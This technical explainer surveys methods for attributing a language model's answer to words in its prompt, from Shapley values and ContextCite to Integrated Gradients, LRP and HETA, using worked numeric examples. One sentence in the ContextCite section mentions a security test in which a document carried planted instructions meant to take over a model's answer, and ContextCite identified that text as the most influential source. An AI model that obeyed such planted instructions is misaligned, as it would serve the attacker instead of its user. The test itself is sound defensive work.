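Shapley values avoid the double counting. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. The analyst adds the words to the prompt one at a time, records what each word adds, and averages over all possible orders. Two words have two orders:

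| Order | Gain from "capital" | Gain from "France" |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" first | −5 − (−9) = 4 | −0.1 − (−5) = 4.9 |
| "France" first | −0.1 − (−6) = 5.9 | −6 − (−9) = 3 |
| Average | 4.95 | 3.95 |

The averages add up to 8.9, the whole difference between the full prompt and the reference input, which is the prompt with neither word. This property is called completeness. Each average is what the word adds on its own plus half of the interaction, which is $4 + 0.95$ for "capital" and $3 + 0.95$ for "France". The equal split is a convention, and an analyst who wants to avoid it can report the separate effects, 4 and 3, and the interaction, 1.9.

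The size of the interaction depends on the score. When the score is probability, adding "capital" alone raises it by less than 0.01 and adding "France" alone raises it by less than 0.003, but adding both raises it by 0.90. Almost all of this increase comes from the interaction, so the two words have nearly equal Shapley values of about 0.45 each.

For $n$ eligible words, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

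where $N$ is the set of eligible words and $v(S)$ is the score of the prompt that keeps only the eligible words in $S$. The sum covers every combination of the other words, so the number of prompts doubles with each additional word. Five words need 32 prompts, twenty need about a million, and a document of 98 sentences would need about $3 \times 10^{29}$.

### Why "Paris" and not "Rome"

Unlike the scores described so far, contrastive scores can show that "capital" and "France" affect the answer in different ways. A contrastive score explains the difference in log-probability between the actual answer and a chosen alternative, which equals the difference between their logits.

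The table uses the same four prompts, again with invented numbers:

| Words present | "Paris" over "Rome" | "Paris" over "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| "capital" only | 0 | 5 |
| "France" only | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 6 | 8 |

With "capital" alone, "Paris" and "Rome" both become more likely, and the difference between them stays at 0. "France" adds 4 to the difference when it comes first and $6 - 0 = 6$ when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. "capital" adds 0 when it comes first and $6 - 4 = 2$ when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.

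The roles are reversed when the comparison is with "Lyon". "France" adds $1 - 1 = 0$ or $8 - 5 = 3$, an average of 1.5. "capital" adds $5 - 1 = 4$ or $8 - 1 = 7$, an average of 5.5. So "France" mainly explains why the answer is a French city, and "capital" explains why it is that particular city.

Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced this approach for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They used leave-one-out and gradients instead of Shapley values. Their version of leave-one-out sets a word's embedding to zero and subtracts the effect on the alternative from the effect on the actual answer. In the comparison with "Rome", it would give "France" 6 and "capital" 2.

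Yin and Neubig argue that predicting a word involves many decisions at once, including its part of speech, tense and meaning, and that an ordinary attribution score mixes the evidence for all of them. In one of their examples, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary explanations usually give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which takes a verb ending in "-ing". Yin and Neubig instead looked for the words that explained why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than a specific alternative. Their method highlighted "dog" when the alternative was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking".

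They also tested the method on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. For instance, "Many teenagers were helping" should be followed by "themselves" rather than "herself", and the evidence for this is the word "teenagers". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations identified this evidence better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word. Contrastive explanations also helped people guess which of two words the model had preferred.

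The result depends on which alternative the analyst chooses. Comparing with an implausible word such as "banana" would mostly show why the model named a city at all.

### Fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite makes removal affordable for long documents by fitting its linear model to a small number of random deletions. The four-prompt example shows how such a fit deals with interactions. Let $z_F$ and $z_C$ be 1 when "France" and "capital" are present and 0 when they are absent. The linear formula with the smallest squared error on the four log-probabilities is

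$$-9.475 + 3.95\, z_F + 4.95\, z_C$$

The weights are the Shapley values, but the formula predicts −9.475, −4.525, −5.525 and −0.575 where the true values are −9, −5, −6 and −0.1. Each prediction is off by 0.475, a quarter of the interaction, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent an interaction.

With three or more words, the weights and the Shapley values usually differ, because Shapley values give equal total weight to every size of combination, while random deletion mostly produces prompts with about half the material missing. ContextCite also fits its weights with a method called LASSO, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

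LASSO works well here because few sentences matter for each statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. By this measure, 95% of statements had at most 11 relevant sentences in news summaries and at most 6 in question answering. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the document's length.

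The ContextCite experiments used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on summaries and two kinds of question answering. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity at finding the sentences whose deletion most reduced the response's probability. It also did better than Kernel SHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values from random removals, especially with few trials. In a security test using a document with planted instructions meant to take over the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

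Explaining a response with 32 trials takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, although the trials can run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the response. In a test on questions about short passages, ContextCite's weights predicted the effects of deleting single words less well than the effects of deleting sentences, though the method still matched or beat the alternatives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

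A sentence can support the answer and still get a low score. If a user supplies an encyclopedia article and asks for the capital of France, the model probably learned the answer in training, so deleting the sentence that names Paris would have little effect.

ContextCite has to run new removals for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that learns from removals on a set of training examples and applies the result to new responses. A language model's attention is split among many units called heads, and some reflect the use of the prompt better than others. AT2 uses the measured effects of random removals to learn how much to rely on each head. For a new response, it only has to combine the attention weights. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that remove text for every example and needed several times less computation,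 but it requires access to the network's internals.

### When the prompt repeats itself

Unlike the words in the four-prompt example, redundant words have a smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that in the prompt "In France, the French capital is", the log-probability of "Paris" is −0.1 with both "France" and "French", −0.3 with either one, and −5 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each word only 0.2, although removing both lowers the log-probability by 4.9. The interaction is −4.5. Shapley values give each word $(4.7 + 0.2)/2 = 2.45$, which adds up to the full 4.9, but the share of each copy still shrinks as the number of copies grows.

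Random removal can completely miss the effect of a fact that the prompt repeats. If ten sentences contain the same fact and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all ten are removed together in only one trial out of 1,024 on average. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say redundant sources are a likely cause of failure for ContextCite, and recommend checking the fitted weights against a few removals that were not used in the fit.

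Some methods look for groups of words instead of scoring each word. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JoPA*, use the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing "doctor" changes little because "patient" implies one, and the same is true in reverse. Leave-one-out would rank "his" as the most important word. JoPA instead looks for the set $S$ of $k$ tokens that, when masked together, most reduces the probability of the original response:

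$$\max_{|S| = k} \; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus S})$$

Trying every set of $k$ tokens would take too long. JoPA calculates gradients once, as a rough guide to which tokens matter, and starts with the $k$ tokens that have the largest gradients. It then repeatedly tries swapping a token in the set for one outside it. It is more likely to pick tokens with larger gradients for a swap, and it keeps the swap only if the probability falls further.

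Chang and colleagues tested it on about 110 prompts from each of three collections. The table gives the share of the response's original probability that remained in LLaMA-2 after masking three tokens, so lower is better:

| Prompts | Random tokens | Captum | Integrated Gradients | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| News | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
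| Mental health counselling | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Captum here means the library's leave-one-out method. JoPA searches directly for sets of words that lower the probability, which partly explains its lead on this measure. But JoPA's selections also changed the model's newly generated responses more, in both wording and meaning. JoPA's advantage over Captum was smaller on a second model, Vicuna. In the researchers' setup, JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while Captum took 20 to 30 minutes.

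The user has to choose how many tokens JoPA returns, and JoPA doesn't divide the credit among them. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* instead looks for a minimal set of words whose removal changes some property of the output, and it allows for random variation between responses. In one example, GPT-2 wrote 100 stories for the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" and 100 more for the same prompt without "horrible". The tone varied a lot in both groups, but it was positive on average when the word was removed.

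Another method is to find a part of the text that is enough to produce the answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a system that searches for a minimal portion of a document from which the model gives the same or an equivalent answer. One application is a database of police records, where journalists need to check the names that a model extracts from files dozens of pages long. BLIP only compares answers, so it also works with commercial models, and it costs about as much as the original query. Asking a model for its evidence was less reliable. The passages GPT-4o picked out reproduced its answer in about 74% of cases.

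When a document states a fact twice, either statement may be enough to produce the answer, so BLIP can return several alternative portions. But the model may not have relied on a portion that is enough to produce the answer. For example, if the question asks for the capital of France, the model might give the same answer with an empty document.

### Shapley values from a stand-in

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has a different way to reduce the computation that Shapley values require. It calculates them exactly, but for a much simpler predictor that stands in for the language model. For every token in the context, it stores the token with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a word in the response, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text leading up to that word. The predictor then chooses the next word by a vote among the tokens that followed those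 passages. A context token gets credit when adding it to the stored tokens makes the predictor choose the right word.

Shapley values for such a predictor take little computation. In the simplest version, where only the closest passage determines the prediction, the work grows in proportion to the length of the context, and the language model never has to run on an altered prompt.

TokenShapley's scores describe the stand-in rather than the language model itself. When the output token is "Paris", only context tokens that are also "Paris" can receive positive scores. In an article about France, the method could highlight the places where the name appears, but not "capital" or "France". This makes it better suited to finding supporting quotations than to measuring what influenced the model.

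On questions whose supporting passages people had marked by hand, TokenShapley found the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama-3, compared with 83.9% for a method based on similar internal activity. Xiao and colleagues also measured how much a news summary's log-probability fell after they deleted the sentences each method selected, where a larger drop is better. The drop was 1.01 for TokenShapley, 0.88 for ContextCite with 8 trials, and 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 trials.

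### How unnatural prompts affect the scores

Any method that runs the model on damaged text risks measuring the effect of the damage itself rather than the importance of the changed words. Chang and colleagues masked three random tokens in prompts of at least 15 words, and the response kept 84% to 97% of its original probability on average. In prompts of that length, the damage alone seems to matter little. A five-token prompt is more fragile, since each deletion removes a fifth of it.

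The methods that best handle interactions between words also rely most on ungrammatical prompts. Leave-one-out changes only one word at a time. The Shapley value of "France" averages how much the word raises the log-probability of "Paris" when "capital" is present (4.9) and when it is absent (3). The second figure comes from comparing "The of France is" with "The of is", and the log-probability of "Paris" after "The of is" may not reflect how the model processes normal English.

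Every substitute has such problems, so it helps to compare several. If "France" scores highly after deletion, masking and averaging, its importance probably does not come from one kind of damage to the prompt. If "capital" scores highly after deletion but not after a swap for "largest city", the model needs some word of that kind, but "largest city" also leads to "Paris". Anyone publishing a score should therefore report the substitute used, as well as the five choices in Nguyen's contract.

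## Tracing the answer back through the network with gradients

Removing words requires running the model again for every altered prompt. An analyst with access to the network's internals can use gradients instead. The gradient of the score for "Paris" with respect to the embedding of "France" measures how fast the score changes when that embedding changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all five prompt tokens in one backward pass. When Liu and colleagues timed one example, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

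The gradient for a word has one number per embedding dimension and describes the effect of tiny changes to the embedding. The analyst wants to know how much the whole word contributed, so the gradient still has to be converted into an attribution score.

### Gradient times input

The simplest solution is to multiply each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products. With $s$ for the score and $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$:

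$$A_i = x_i^\top \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model such as $s = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, this gives exactly what each input adds to the score. Language models are not linear, and a simple product shows the problem this causes. Let $a$ be 1 if the prompt contains "capital" and 0 if it doesn't, let $b$ be the same for "France", and suppose the score for "Paris" is $f(a,b) = ab$. The score is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise.

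The derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $a$. Both equal 1 at the real prompt, $(1,1)$, so each word gets an attribution of 1. The attributions add up to 2, although the two words together raised the score only from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out double-counts in the same way.

Gradient times input can also give too little credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though it caused the whole rise.

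### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to solve both problems. The analyst chooses a reference input $x'$, moves in a straight line from there to the real input $x$, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position on the path, from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real prompt. In the product example, the path runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and $a$ and $b$ both equal $\alpha$, so the derivative with respect to $a$ is $\alpha$, which averages one half. The words "capital" and "France" score one half each, and the total matches the actual rise of 1. In the example with the flat curve, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying this average by the distance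 of 2 gives $x$ its full credit of 1.

Integrated Gradients therefore satisfies completeness, as Shapley values do:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = s(x) - s(x')$$

It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives the function's total change. The function must be continuous and have a slope almost everywhere.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points. For the product example, this gives:

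| Steps | Score for each word | Sum (exact value: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.01 |

With one step, the only point is the real prompt, and the method reduces to gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum with the actual difference and adding steps if they don't match. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so Integrated Gradients needs more computation than leave-one-out for a five-token prompt. It can need much less for a long document, because the number of steps doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

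Other paths also satisfy completeness. If the path first raises $a$ from 0 to 1 and then raises $b$, "capital" scores 0 and "France" scores 1. Reversing the order swaps the scores, and averaging the two orders gives the Shapley values, one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs depend on which kinds of method they consider. Shapley values, which average over several paths, also treat interchangeable inputs equally but can differ from Integrated Gradients. If the score is the smaller of two inputs with values 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat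 subjective.

In one test, a model sorted questions by the type of answer they need. Integrated Gradients attributed its predictions to sensible phrases, such as "how many" for questions with numeric answers, but also showed that the name "charles" pushed the model towards the yes-or-no category.

The straight line poses a problem specific to text because it passes through vectors that belong to no word, such as the midpoint between a vector of zeros and the embedding of "France". Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes a variant called UDIG that follows a curved path closer to real word embeddings and does better on sentiment and question-answering tasks.

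### Choosing the reference input

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the model's output on the prompt and its output on a reference input, so the total of the scores depends on the reference. Suppose the log-probability of "Paris" is −0.22 for the real prompt, −9 for five vectors of zeros and −12 for five end-of-sequence tokens. The scores add up to 8.78 nats with the zero vectors as the reference and 11.78 nats with the end-of-sequence tokens.

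The reference can also change how the words share the credit. In the product example, suppose the reference is $(0.5, 0)$, because the embedding of the reference token partly resembles that of "capital". The score there is still 0, so the total to explain is still 1. But $a$ now rises only from 0.5 to 1 while $b$ rises from 0 to 1:

- "capital" scores its distance times the average of $b$, or $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.
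- "France" scores its distance times the average of $a$, or $1 \times 0.75 = 0.75$.

"France" now gets three times as much credit as "capital", whereas they got equal credit with the reference $(0,0)$. Completeness holds for both references, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Autoregressive models lack the trained mask token of masked diffusion models, and the usual substitutes all have drawbacks:

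- A zero embedding is the most common choice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it for text because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. However, it isn't a valid input, and the model never met it in training.
- A padding token fills up short texts when a program processes several at once. Models normally ignore padded positions, so the token's embedding may have no learned meaning.
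- An end-of-sequence token does have a learned meaning, but the wrong one. It marks the end of a text, so the scores compare the prompt with a boundary between texts.
- The average of all embeddings represents a typical token, though again no actual token has that embedding.

As with word removal, it helps to compare several references and check whether "France" still ranks above "capital".

The reference can also keep some of the real tokens. Those tokens get exactly zero credit, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for them. Nguyen uses this to hold generated text fixed. If the model has generated "the city of" and the next word to explain is "Paris", the reference keeps those three words and replaces only the prompt.

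### When the model switches experts along the path

Completeness can fail in a mixture-of-experts model because the model's output can change discontinuously. For every token, a router scores the sub-networks, called experts, and the few highest-scoring experts process the token. Along the path from the reference to the prompt, the scores change gradually, but the selection changes abruptly when one expert overtakes another. The two experts have equal scores at that point but different outputs, so the layer's output jumps. The gradients before and after the switch do not reflect this jump.

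For example, suppose expert A handles the first 60% of the path and produces a score of $\alpha$, and expert B handles the rest and produces $\alpha + 2$. The score rises from 0 to 3, but its slope is 1 everywhere except at the switch, so the Integrated Gradients attributions add up to only 1. The missing 2 is the jump at the switch, and taking more steps cannot recover it.

Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE with 60 questions, using the logit as the score and zero embeddings as the reference. The residual is the gap between the sum of the attribution scores and the actual change in the logit, as a percentage of that change. Nguyen compared letting the router select experts anew at every point on the path with freezing the selection it had made for the real prompt.

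| Steps | Median residual, routing recomputed | Median residual, routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

A residual of 121% means that the error was larger than the whole change in the logit. With recomputed routing, more steps did not reliably reduce the error, probably because each number of steps samples different stretches between routing switches. Freezing the routing lowered the residual for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. The same code gave the exact scores on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely. In pilot tests on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral 8x7B, recomputed routing also produced large and erratic residuals. Freezing the routing changed these residuals substantially but did not make them low and stable.

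Freezing the routing also changes what the attribution explains. If expert B handles the whole path in the example above, the score rises from 2 to 3, and Integrated Gradients accounts for all of that rise. But the change to explain shrinks from 3 to 1, because the words no longer get credit for affecting which expert the router selects. If "France" mattered mainly because it sent tokens to a particular expert, frozen routing would hide that effect.

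The remaining 17% must come from somewhere else, possibly the normalisation layers, which rescale vectors to a standard size and can turn a tiny step near a zero reference into a large change. A high residual means the scores do not add up to the total they should, though their ranking may still be useful.

### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

Attention weights look like ready-made attribution scores. In each attention head, the model computes how much the position of "is" should take from each position up to and including its own. These weights are never negative, add up to 1 and need no gradients. But they describe only one part of the calculation:

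- A weight controls how much of a position's vector the head adds, but the vector's size matters too. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 1 adds less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 10.
- After the first layer, the vector at "France" also contains information from "The capital of". Attention to that position is no longer attention to the word alone.
- The weights leave out the small networks between attention operations, where earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge.
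- They are the same whether the analyst wants to explain "Paris" or "Lyon".

Bau Lab's notes also describe experiments by Jain and Wallace from 2019, in which very different attention patterns often led to the same prediction.

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to follow information back to the prompt. This handles the mixing between positions but not the other problems. AT2, described in the previous section, gets better results because it does not treat all heads alike.

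### Passing credit back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) includes the parts of the network that attention weights leave out. It starts with the logit of "Paris", 9.78 in the earlier example, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from amounts that constant terms absorb. The relevance that reaches the embedding of "France" is the word's score.

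Simple proportions do not work for every operation in a language model. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the difficult ones:

- Products: attention multiplies vectors by attention weights, and AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor. For $ab$, this gives "capital" and "France" one half each, as Integrated Gradients does, but without a path.
- Activation functions: these transform one number into another, and AttnLRP passes the relevance through unchanged. Gradient times input multiplies by the local slope, so little credit gets through where the curve is flat.
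- Softmax within attention: even if all its inputs are zero, softmax gives every position an equal weight. This part of the output does not come from the input, so a constant term absorbs some of the relevance.
- Normalisation: a standard linear approximation would lose about 99% of the relevance here. AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as fixed and passes everything on.

Gradient times input approximates the whole network with one linear function, while AttnLRP divides the credit separately at each operation. AttnLRP still takes only about as much compute as one backward pass, and it runs the model only on the real prompt, so no experts switch during the calculation.

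Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods in two ways. On Wikipedia text, they replaced LLaMA 2-7B's prompt tokens one by one in the order given by each method's ranking, once starting with the most important token and once with the least important. A larger difference between the two runs indicated a better ranking. They also gave Mixtral 8x7B questions about passages in which the answers were marked, and counted how often the highest-scoring token was part of the answer.

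| Method | Wikipedia, LLaMA 2 | Top token in the answer, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.05 | 68% |
| Attention rollout | −3.49 | 5% |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 9.79 | 91% |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 96% |

Plain attention rollout did worse than random scores on the Wikipedia text, but weighting attention by gradients brought it close to AttnLRP. CP-LRP is an older version of relevance propagation that treats attention weights as constants. The second test assumes that the model relies on the marked answer, which is plausible but not certain.

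AttnLRP's scores depend on how a program carries out a calculation as well as on its result. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the last step splits the relevance equally between their product and the 4, so the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives each number 8 in both cases, since it depends only on the function. The researchers also built two small image classifiers that computed the same function but multiplied in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79.

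They then compared several methods with leave-one-out on BERT, an older model that they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences and film reviews. On the sentences, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.08 for attention rollout and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On the longer reviews, the two versions of relevance propagation were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. CP-LRP's advantage on sentences conflicts with the results on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, but the tests differ. Leave-one-out removes a single token, whereas Achtibat and colleagues replaced more and more tokens. BERT was also used here to classify text rather than generate it.

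Comparisons between versions of LRP also depend on implementation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early LRP implementations for transformers applied the rules only inside attention and skipped the small networks between attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions still ignore positional encoding, which marks each token's place, and so lose some relevance.

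In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to long prompts that ask a model to write optimisation algorithms. They computed relevance for the prompt and the code generated so far, but kept only the scores of prompt tokens. The example code in the prompt and the instructions attached to it had the most influence. They then put established algorithms into the prompt as examples. Combined with a very simple search procedure, this approach had a better average rank than six more elaborate methods in five of six settings. This fits the attribution results but does not prove that the individual scores were accurate.

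### Following information through the layers

Another approach traces which positions and layers the information passed through. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat the network as a graph with a node for each token's vector at each layer. Each vector is the sum of its previous value, what attention brought from each position, and the small network's output. The algorithm starts with the final vector at "is" and works backwards, keeping only connections whose importance exceeds a threshold.

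The importance of a part $z$ depends on how close it is to the whole sum $y$:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

The bars stand for the sum of a vector's absolute values. Suppose that attention brings $(3,1)$ from "France" and $(1,1)$ from "capital", which add up to $(4,2)$. Their proximities to this sum are $6 - 2 = 4$ and $6 - 4 = 2$. Dividing each proximity by their total, $6$, gives "France" an importance of two thirds and "capital" one third.

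This calculation needs no gradients. A gradient measures how the score for "Paris" would respond to a change, including one in the attention weights. Information flow routes treat those weights as constants and measure how much each part of a vector contributes to the sum. The routes also do not depend on the chosen answer, so they are the same for "Paris" and "Lyon" after the same prompt. A part that points against the sum gets zero importance rather than a negative score.

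Ferrando and Voita tested the method on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". It found most of the attention heads that researchers had identified by swapping activity inside the network. It took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated version of the swapping approach took 8 minutes. It also found heads that are active in almost any sentence, such as those that look at the previous token. These disappeared when the researchers subtracted the results for a contrasting set of sentences. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, also reports that the method tends to find larger and more generic sets of components. The method is therefore more useful for seeing how information from "France" reached the answer than for dividing credit among the five prompt tokens.

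### Jacobian Scopes

Jacobian Scopes, whose formula appeared earlier, use the length of the gradient without multiplying it by the embedding. The three versions are Semantic Scope for one token's logit, Fisher Scope for the whole prediction, and Temperature Scope for confidence. For $ab$, both words would score 1, because the scores measure sensitivity and do not divide up a total.

Liu and colleagues tested the three versions on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One task, LAMBADA, requires the model to predict the last word of a passage from clues spread throughout it. The other was translation from German to English. They replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table shows the combined size of the fall on LAMBADA for the larger models, where higher is better:

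| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.78 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

Fisher and Temperature Scope do not use the correct token, yet they did at least as well as Semantic Scope here. Liu and colleagues conclude that influence on the whole prediction is a better guide to what matters than influence on one logit. The evidence is modest, since most differences are only a few hundredths and the clearest lead is Temperature Scope's on Qwen. Still, the results show that an analyst can get useful scores without choosing a target token.

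Integrated Gradients did no better than gradient times input in any column, though it takes much more computation. It was far ahead in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues, so its advantage seems to depend on the model, the text and the test.

The three versions also suit different questions. In a sentence about a person's politics, Semantic Scope linked the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". Temperature Scope showed which earlier numbers influenced a LLaMA model as it continued a series. In a chaotic but patterned series, the most influential numbers came from earlier stretches that resembled the latest one, while in a random walk, recent numbers mattered more.

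All three versions describe only the effects of small changes to the real prompt. They can also give high scores to the first few tokens of a text because many attention heads attend to these tokens regardless of which words they represent. This could explain a high score for "The" in the France prompt.

### HETA and second-order effects

A gradient can be zero even though a larger change would affect the score. In the product example, where the score is $ab$, both gradients are zero at the reference $(0,0)$, yet adding both words raises the score to 1. The second derivatives, which measure how the gradients change, capture this effect. The derivative with respect to $a$ and then $b$ is 1, which accounts for the whole rise.

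Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives to an attribution score with three parts:

$$A_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a share of attention that accounts for vector size and follows only paths that lead to the predicted token. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the log-probability, using its second derivatives. $I_i$ measures how much the whole prediction changes when the analyst masks token $i$. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5 in the experiments. The scores are never negative, so they do not distinguish evidence for "Paris" from evidence against it. They also do not satisfy completeness.

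The curvature part is limited because it uses only second derivatives within a single token's embedding. For $ab$, these derivatives are zero, because the score is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. The interaction between "capital" and "France" would therefore not appear in $S_i$, and only the masking part would detect that both words matter.

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models, from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1-70B. One task places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". They judged each method by altering the input according to its attribution scores and recording how the prediction changed. On this task with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on their main measure, compared with 2.05 for the next best method, 1.87 for Integrated Gradients and 0.41 for attention rollout. With Llama-3.1-70B, HETA scored 9.9 and the next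 best method 1.55. Changing settings such as temperature altered HETA's results by less than 1% and the other methods' results by more than 2%.

HETA's lead is large, but its score already includes the change caused by masking a token, so a test that disturbs the input probably favours it. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers joined a story passage to a science passage that contained the answer to a question, and subtracted the story's share of the credit from the science passage's share. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, ahead of all the other methods. However, two shares of a total of 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so these figures do not fit the stated definition and are hard to interpret.

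HETA also needs more time and memory than the other gradient methods, especially for long texts. To limit both, Pramanik and colleagues approximated the second derivatives within windows of 512 tokens, and for Llama-3.1-70B they computed them only in the last six layers.

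## Answers that come after the model has written other text

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and the model replies "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin." When the model predicts "Austin", its input includes "Texas", which it wrote itself. Because "Texas" makes "Austin" very likely, most attribution methods give "Texas" much of the credit. But the model wrote "Texas" because the prompt mentioned Dallas, and attribution scores for "Austin" alone don't show that connection.

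The problem grows with the length of the reply, and many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. It does not arise when the model answers immediately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "Austin" in the experiment described earlier, because there is no earlier output to attribute the answer to.

### Direct and indirect effects

"Dallas" can affect the answer in two ways. The effect is direct when the model reads the word in the prompt while predicting "Austin". It is indirect when the word leads the model to write "Texas", which then makes "Austin" likely. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes causal mediation analysis, a method that splits the total effect of a cause into direct and indirect effects.

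To measure them, an analyst can combine two prompts with two written texts. One prompt asks about Dallas and the other about Oakland. One text begins "Dallas is in Texas" and the other "Oakland is in California", and both go on with "so the capital is". With invented numbers:

| City in the prompt | State in the written text | Log-probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | −0.1 |
| Oakland | Texas | −0.5 |
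| Dallas | California | −6.0 |
| Oakland | California | −9.0 |

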